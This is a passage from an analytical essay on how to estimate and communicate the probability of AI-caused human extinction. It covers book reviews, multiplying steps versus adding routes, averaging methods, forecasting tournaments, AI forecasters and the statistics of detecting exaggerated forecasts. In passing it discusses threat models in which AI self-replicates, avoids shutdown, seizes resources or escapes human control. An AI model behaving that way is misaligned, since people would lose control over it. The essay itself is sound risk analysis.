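In *More Was Possible*, Collier worries about superintelligence too, but she thinks the book's certainty depends on a premise it hardly mentions, that AI will jump suddenly from subhuman to superhuman. If progress is more continuous, engineers can practice on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and they get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. He may be right that AI would develop strange goals at any speed. But to show that alignment will certainly fail, and not just that it will be hard, he needs a reason why lessons from weaker systems won't carry over, and a sudden jump would be the most obvious one.

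Collier also points out that the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand, and he argued that its values would shift as it improved itself. The book argues that its values will be alien because nobody writes them by hand. She calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". It is fine to have two arguments for one conclusion, but the newer argument can't be the source of confidence that predates it.

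Other reviewers accept the warning but not the certainty. *Book review* (2025), on the blog Bayesian Investor, recommends the book to anyone who isn't at least mildly worried, but calls its dismissal of some safety strategies overconfident. It cites Arthur C. Clarke's rule that distinguished elderly scientists are usually right when they say something is possible and usually wrong when they say it is impossible. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the thesis unproven. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that an overconfident "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

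In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI researcher Max Harms answers the charge of overconfidence. He says the book argues that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks nobody should become extremely confident after reading one short book on a controversial topic. He attributes the authors' own pessimism to the many years they spent looking for solutions without finding any. Harms defends the book candidly, but he concedes most of what the reviewers wanted. If the certainty comes from years of private effort, outsiders can't check it and have to decide how far to trust the people who made that effort.

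Misplaced certainty about disaster can also do harm. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* warns that it can lead people to neglect other risks. It can also affect which remedies people choose. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and Collier writes that mainstream safety organizations would have to give up valuable work to support such a plan.

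### Confident dismissals

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that lacks extraordinary evidence and rests on "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The headline rules out extinction, but this criticism gives readers no reason to do so, even if it is entirely correct.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, makes a positive case for safety. It argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals have such drives because they had to compete to survive and reproduce, and a machine that didn't evolve doesn't need them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake. It is a weaker reply to Soares, who expects an AI to take resources because they help with almost any goal. A near-certain forecast of safety would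 also require showing that developers can reliably choose an AI's goal.

Alexander's review lists worse arguments. Some people treat one failed prediction as proof that all predictions fail. Others say that nothing can destroy humanity because nothing has yet. Still others demand a precise mathematical model of the catastrophe, yet worry without any model that AI will erode social trust. He does take seriously the objection that the danger depends on a series of developments, any of which might fail or take decades. But he finds it hard to assign them probabilities that put the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5–10%. He doesn't show the calculation, so this is only his judgment.

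He is more sympathetic to the instinct behind the bad arguments. The instinct is to ignore a claim with drastic implications when it isn't obviously true and acting on it would be inconvenient. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts this way. The habit has spared the world dozens of drastic responses to disasters that never came, but it also left people unprepared for COVID-19.

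A record of false alarms can justify a low probability, but how low depends on the length of the record. Suppose 24 comparable warnings all proved false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for short records, adds one to the number of true warnings and two to the total, which gives the next warning a 1 in 26 chance of being true, or about 4%. Some people put the risk from AI at one in a million, but they would need about a million false alarms to get that figure from the record alone.

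### Adding steps and adding routes

Someone who is fairly unsure about each step or route to disaster can still approach certainty, in either direction, by listing more of them. Suppose a disaster requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of disaster is 0.8^6, or 26%. Now suppose there are six independent routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 20% chance. The chance of avoiding all six is 0.8^6, so the chance of disaster is 74%. The chance of disaster would be about 1% with twenty required steps and about 99% with twenty routes.

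The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five steps in his review of the book. Harms reproduces them, and the table shows how they reduce the risk.

| How people might avoid disaster | Chance, if everything above it fails | Chance of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
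| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He still finds 2.6% appalling and wants the world to do far more about the danger. But Harms thinks the number is much too low and blames what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to revise their views too little as they imagine passing each one, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and choose middling probabilities throughout. Nate Silver's 2% for Donald Trump, described earlier, also came from multiplying stages.

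Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and replied that he had assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. It is hard to tell whether he adjusted his estimates enough. If ordinary training had failed to make AI safe, alignment would probably be harder than he now thinks, and better methods would be less likely to work. Lowering the third and fourth chances in the table from 70% and 60% to 50% and 40% would raise the result from 2.6% to 6.5%. He separately gives an 8% chance to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. If these don't overlap with the catastrophes covered by his 2.6%, his total is over 10%, close to Evan Hubinger's figure.

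The opposite error is also possible. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% "feels like a reasonable outside view". Over the century, those yearly risks compound to a 63% chance of extinction.

A forecaster who can't decide between steps and routes could give some weight to each. Nuño Sempere suggests this in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), although he thinks AI risk looks more like a series of steps. In the six-item example, putting three quarters of the weight on steps and one quarter on routes would give 38%. The answer depends heavily on the weights, but readers can see what they are.

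Stating a probability to two decimal places does not make it reliable. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) appeared just over a year after Robins had published a figure of 3.38%.

### How the choice of average produced 1.6%

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, obtained a very low estimate of AI risk from people who were fairly worried about it. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model. Their answers implied a risk of about 18.7% if he ignored the differences between respondents. He then had a computer calculate 5,000 results, each time picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

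His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts all 5,000 results to odds, multiplies them, takes the 5,000th root and converts the answer back to a probability. The simple average of the same results was much higher, at roughly 15%, which the sponsor of the essay contest he had entered already assumed.

An example with two results shows why the averages differ so much. If one is 0.1% and the other is 30%, their simple average is about 15%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 2%, because very small probabilities pull the geometric mean down sharply. Bates changed any answer of 0% to 1% before he began. Without that change, a single 0% could have reduced the final figure to zero.

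The simple average is right if the results describe possible worlds and nobody knows which is ours, as with Friedman and Zeckhauser's two urns. The geometric mean of odds is better suited to tasks such as combining the opinions of several forecasters, but Bates's 5,000 results are not opinions from separate forecasters.

Bates cared more about the spread than about the 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that if we don't, the risk is much higher than most people think. Both statements are compatible with an average of 15%. He recommended spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in, above all by studying whether people could contain an AI that misbehaved.

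### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how to allow for model error in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let s be the chance that an argument is sound, p the probability it gives for the disaster, and r the probability of the disaster if the argument is unsound. Then:

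overall probability = s × p + (1 − s) × r

If an argument that puts the risk of disaster at 99% has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk would otherwise be 20%, the overall probability of disaster is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 83%. If an argument that puts the risk at one in a million is 99% likely to be sound, and the risk would otherwise be 1%, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000.

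The correction changes both forecasts substantially. It multiplies the risk in the safety example by a hundred and raises the chance of survival in the other example from 1% to 17%. In the safety example, nearly all of the final risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A better calculation that reduced p to one in a billion would therefore make almost no difference, but a second, independent argument for safety might make a large one.

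The formula also shows how sure of an argument someone must be to hold an extreme view. With the same p of 99% and r of 20%, an overall figure of 95% requires about 95% confidence that the argument for disaster is sound. If r is 1%, Ball's figure of less than 0.1% requires more than 90% confidence in the argument for safety, and one in a million requires at least 99.99%. It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.99% confidence in an argument about a technology that nobody has built yet.

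People can still disagree about r, which they have to estimate without relying on the argument being examined. Someone who thinks the risk would be one in a million even without a particular argument for safety can still be confident of safety if that argument fails. For Yudkowsky and Soares, r is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone for some reason they haven't given, or that they reached the right conclusion by the wrong steps.

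### Warning without a number

People who want to warn the public could leave out probabilities. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) advises people worried about extinction to drop the term. His main reasons are that people use it for different events and deadlines, that it now marks the speaker as a member of one subculture, and that most listeners find explicit probabilities strange. He argues that attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easier to reject.

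King observes that campaigners persuaded the world to take nuclear war, climate change and asteroids seriously without centering the discussion on specific numbers. He suggests telling general audiences that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". He would give probabilities only to people who are used to them, and only for events the speaker has defined. He labels his post "complete speculation". A commenter adds that a p(doom) encourages fatalism because it seems like a constant of nature, when it depends on what people do.

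A reader of the post replied that saying "it's risky" invites the answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and that probabilities are the only way to answer that argument. King thought this was acceptable, because the other person would then have been the one to raise probability.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the number is a quick way to begin a conversation. If an employee of an AI company says less than 1%, the conversation can turn to the arguments for concern. If the employee says 80%, it can move on to what people in that job should do. Either answer also invites the question "why?". The host of Tegmark and Ball's debate said it became clearer once both had given figures that explained their different policies. The post agrees that the term isn't worth spreading and that two well-informed people should discuss other things. The two posts differ less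 than their titles suggest, since both want people to focus mainly on reasons and disagree about whether a number is a good way to get to them.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares and Yudkowsky defend a blunter kind of warning. They criticize people who fear extinction but talk to politicians about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism because those topics sound more respectable. They say that listeners notice the evasion, that the remedies for those problems won't stop superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually. Soares recalls a dinner at which guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of a superintelligence that could arrive within three years. This suggests that some politicians are open to plain warnings, though those who have dinner with Soares may be more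 receptive than most.

The best-known warning without a number is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison gives readers a sense of scale, and people with quite different estimates, including Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, could sign the statement. But it can't help a government choose between an audit requirement and a worldwide halt, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with it.

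### Whether audiences prefer certainty

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people did not dislike advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who called one outcome more likely than another, but did think less of advisers who said they were "not sure". Their paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice before forecasting uncertain events and either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Those who chose were more likely to pick the adviser whose advice was uncertain. These results are relevant to some advocates' worry that an honest "10%, but I'm very unsure" will lose to a flat prediction.

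In 12 later studies with 17,615 participants, published in 2023, Gaertig and Simmons gave people an adviser's best guess about matters such as sports results or future COVID-19 deaths. Some participants also saw a range around the guess. In all but one study, those who saw the range were at least slightly more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast in place of their own.

An adviser therefore seems to gain from speaking confidently, but not from pretending that the outcome is certain. "I have studied this for ten years, and I think the chance is between 5% and 30%" should be better received than "I'm not sure, maybe 15%". Unlike forecasts of human extinction, however, sports forecasts can be checked within days, don't require anyone to change the economy, and give few listeners a political reason to reject them. The experiments weaken the claim that the public demands certainty, but they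 don't show that stating a p(doom) persuades anyone.

The choice between a number and a plain warning depends more on four other matters. If some people have shown skill at forecasting rare disasters, policymakers should consider their numbers; if nobody has, the reasons behind a forecast matter more. If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, a warning or a conditional forecast may be more honest than a single p(doom). The record of past predictions of technological disaster and past assurances of safety can show which kind of confidence has misled people more often. A number is less reliable if the person giving it gains attention, money or friends by making it high or low.

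## Whether anyone has shown skill at forecasting catastrophe

Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, because it has never happened. Researchers have instead asked the same people about extinction and about events in the next few years, then checked whether those who forecast the near-term events accurately think differently about extinction from those who didn't.

### The tournament of 2022

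The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the largest attempt so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions) or experts on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about the rest of the century. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and read another team's arguments before giving their final answers.

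The final median forecasts for extinction by AI by 2100 were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, and for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. The organizers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because the outcomes won't be known until 2100.

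Months of debate would normally bring well-informed people's estimates closer together, but participants in this debate who later commented on the announcement remembered anonymous usernames, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the experts' 3% may partly reflect who agreed to spend months on such a project.

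People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. They would have little reason to do so if their estimates came mainly from knowledge of AI. This suggests that people disagree partly because they differ in their general sense of how fragile civilization is.

### Eight weeks with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the institute held a smaller and more intensive debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent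 31.

The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said something other than the arguments had moved them. Andrew Lohn tried to reconcile the starting figures with his triplets.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 that would most change their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would shift their views. A negative result would reassure the worried group. Yet the researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

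The groups' views were closer than their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI will lead to at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement about this century is about how quickly AI will take over from people. When the researchers asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

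One reader of the study thought that an argument is probably poor if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That inference is fair if their records cover arguments of this kind, which is disputed. Another reader noticed that the worried group had summarized its own case as "non-extinction requires many things to go right", and that the skeptics' summary of that case left this out. The skeptics may have been multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to disaster, while the worried group was adding up the probabilities of the different ways it could happen.

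### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares scores on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

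So the participants had some skill, but individually they did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That limits what the comparison can show about catastrophes, since anyone who always predicts no change will score well until a catastrophe happens.

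Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so Shendruk's complaint that combining baseless numbers gives one baseless number doesn't hold for short-range questions like these. The median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule.

But nearly everyone underestimated AI, so the median forecast did too. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

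| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were consistently less wrong than the superforecasters. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but only if the four outcomes were independent. They are far from independent, because all four depend on how fast language models improved.

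Superforecasters and experts were more wrong about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and green technology, experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

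The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose forecasts of extinction to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of every long-term risk it examined. Skill may still matter, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, and that would hide a moderate correlation. But these data don't support preferring 0.38% to 3% because of the superforecasters' record, or preferring 3% because the experts forecast AI better.

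### Who expected AI to improve this fast

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compares many people's forecasts with events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever those leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

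Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel.

The biggest surprise was in mathematical research. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a prize of $1 million each, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of these. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer forecast from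 the LEAP panel, whose median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or give substantial help, by 2040. Todd himself gave 7% for the end of 2027.

Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. The misses also count for less than their number suggests, because they share a cause. AI improved faster than the earlier trend, so forecasts of mathematics, programming and company revenue were each too low. Someone who always expects rapid change would have seemed a very good forecaster in these two years.

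Skill at forecasting what AI can do may also not extend to what people will do about it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he led the team behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, then AI agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but the team expected China to centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, and the companies still compete.

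Evan Hubinger's p(doom) depends on how capable AI becomes, whether researchers can control it, and how companies and governments react. The people with the best forecasting records have shown skill mainly at predicting capabilities, which seriously weakens the case for trusting a p(doom) because its author foresaw the technology.

### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the LEAP panel's ninth wave of questions, experts gave their latest estimates of the risk that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

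In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast similar events. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, which are the median of four models' answers on 10 September. The table compares them with the median LEAP expert's answers.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
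|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and those for 2030 are about twelve times as high. Conditional forecasts are hard to interpret, because worlds with rapid progress may differ from the others in further ways. But the overall estimates in the middle row may be too low, because they depend on how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. In a simplified case where only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible, an overall 2% by 2050 implies a 25% chance of rapid progress (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%). If the right chance was 75%, the same beliefs about danger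 would give 4%.

Definitions still explain some of the largest gaps between surveys. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, far above LEAP's 0.3%. But the MIT study counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, as well as intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP asked separately about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together those answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031, much closer to the MIT figures. Even the institute's own launch post for AIRO changes a definition, restating Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as a chance of human extinction.

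The launch estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) was 6% by 2050, slightly above the "under 5%" that Harford reported. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The models repeat this weekly, so some movement in the estimate is normal. Individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a narrow spread by the standards of human experts.

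That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them could find the published human estimates online. When the evidence is thin, a sensible researcher who has read that experts say 2% and worried insiders say 25% will probably choose a number in between. AIRO is useful for tracking how estimates change from week to week under a fixed definition, but its four models do not provide four more independent opinions.

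### How good AI forecasters are

The case for taking AIRO seriously depends on how well AI forecasts other things, and it now forecasts ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, with questions about data such as share prices and about events people bet on. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A system from the company Cassi AI scored higher than the superforecasters' median on the betting questions, which depend more on judgment and less on looking up data.

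Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objected that an AI system may simply copy betting prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. There is no well-informed market in human extinction to copy, so we could learn nothing about AIRO from success achieved by copying prices.

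Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Rough equality is consistent with that prediction, but a clear AI lead next year would refute it.

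Scott Alexander is enthusiastic about these systems and also clear about what nobody has tested. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published in November, he lists three gaps:

- **Conditional questions.** About a year earlier, the institute had found AI significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.
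- **Causal questions.** A government wants to know whether a law would reduce a danger, and not only whether countries with the law will turn out safer. The institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.
- **AI progress.** Human and AI forecasters alike have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

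A useful p(doom) needs all three. The probability depends on how fast AI improves, and a government would want to know how its policies would change the figure.

Alexander gives a candid example of discounting an unwelcome forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July, he asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to agree to a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may be right, since there is little evidence about how they handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events. But he could have given the same reason for ignoring any p(doom) from these systems, high or low.

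### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Even if someone collected far more forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record could never show who is right about rare disasters. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows and states the true probability of every event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every smaller risk. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of having the better average log score. With the Brier score, they would each need about a trillion.

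The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. This assumption greatly affects the result, because most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck on questions where both would have given the same forecast. It is like timing two runners on different courses in different weather to find out which is slightly faster.

The expected advantage is easy to work out. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. On a question with a true probability p below ε, F's expected lead in log score is

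p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over p from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, so the average lead over all questions is 0.000025.

When F and G answer different questions, that tiny lead has to show through the luck in both sets of scores. A single log score in this setup has a variance of 0.25. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average lead must be 1.645 times its standard error, which requires

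1.645² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion questions each

Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is 1/ε⁴, a rough scaling that leaves out the constants. With the constants, their conclusion looks even stronger.

Now let F and G answer the same questions. On the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, they give identical forecasts and get identical scores, so luck on those questions cancels exactly. On the remaining 1%, the difference between their scores has a mean of about ε/4 and a variance that is also about ε/4. The number of these low-probability questions needed is therefore

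1.645² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080

Unlikely events make up one question in a hundred, so F and G would need about 108,000 questions in all, roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000 questions instead of a trillion. These numbers are approximate because only about five of the 1,080 unlikely events would happen, but the true numbers are not much larger.

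An organizer could reduce the work further by skipping the other 107,000 questions and asking only about events that at least one forecaster considers very unlikely. G is also a subtle exaggerator, who often says 1% when the truth is 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million. About 300 questions would be enough to detect such people, because if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

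The same approach works for the gap between the tournament's groups. Suppose AI experts give each of a series of independent events a 3% probability, and superforecasters give each 0.38%. If one group's figure is correct, that group would have at least a 95% chance of having the better log score after about 260 events.

Collecting answers on this scale was impractical when superforecasters charged thousands of dollars and took weeks. Alexander's AI forecast of whether colds would halve by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, one system could answer 1,080 questions for under $9,000. Finding enough questions with independent outcomes is harder. A thousand questions about AI accidents in 2027 might all have bad outcomes because of one widely used model, and would then count as only a few independent questions.

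So the claim that exaggeration of rare risks is "empirically undetectable" is wrong for forecasters who answer the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection still holds, because someone could be well calibrated on a thousand unlikely elections, bankruptcies and storms and still know nothing about whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

### What would settle the matter

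The remaining disagreement is whether skill at forecasting questions people can check carries over to the question of catastrophe, which they can't. Several possible results would bear on this.

The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that will be strong evidence for the experts, who thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, that will be very slight evidence for the superforecasters, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%. The 2030 answers will also show whether people who were accurate over eight years differ in their views about extinction, which 38 questions over three years could not show.

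A more direct test would be to ask many forecasters, human and AI, for the chances of AI accidents of increasing severity, such as ones that kill 50, 1,000 or 100,000 people. Most of the forecasts for the worst accidents should be very low. If events given a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred, even for the more severe accidents, it would be reasonable to give some weight to the same forecasters' estimates for disasters one step worse than any so far. If forecasters do well on small accidents but increasingly badly on larger ones, their record would not justify trusting their forecasts of extinction.

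Organizers could also test whether skill transfers between subjects. They could rank forecasters by their accuracy on what AI systems can do, then check whether the ranking also predicts their accuracy on how governments respond, how often safety measures fail and how much damage results. Nardo's examples suggest it won't, but they come from a few authors. If the same people were the most accurate on all these subjects, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with an election forecaster who announces an alien landing would be much weaker.

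This could show whether the people who give 10%, or 0.1%, usually exaggerate or understate the dangers closest to extinction, but it could not show that 10% is the right figure for extinction by 2036. The answers due in 2030 would arrive six years before Hubinger's deadline, but too late for anyone who expects the decisive systems before 2030.

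## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

The tests of skill described so far all assume that a forecast has no effect on the event, but a published p(doom) may have one. If a government reads that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and responds with strict controls, the chance may no longer be 20%, and the forecast may turn out wrong only because the government acted on it.

Few forecasts have that much influence. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that predicting when the sun will swallow the Earth doesn't change how fast the sun burns hydrogen. Another blogger's p(doom) probably has almost no effect on AI policy. Evan Hubinger's figure is more likely to affect it, since a British politician cited him when calling for a treaty.

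### From Jonah to performative prediction

In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and the prophecy fails. Such a forecast is called self-defeating because publishing it makes the predicted event less likely.

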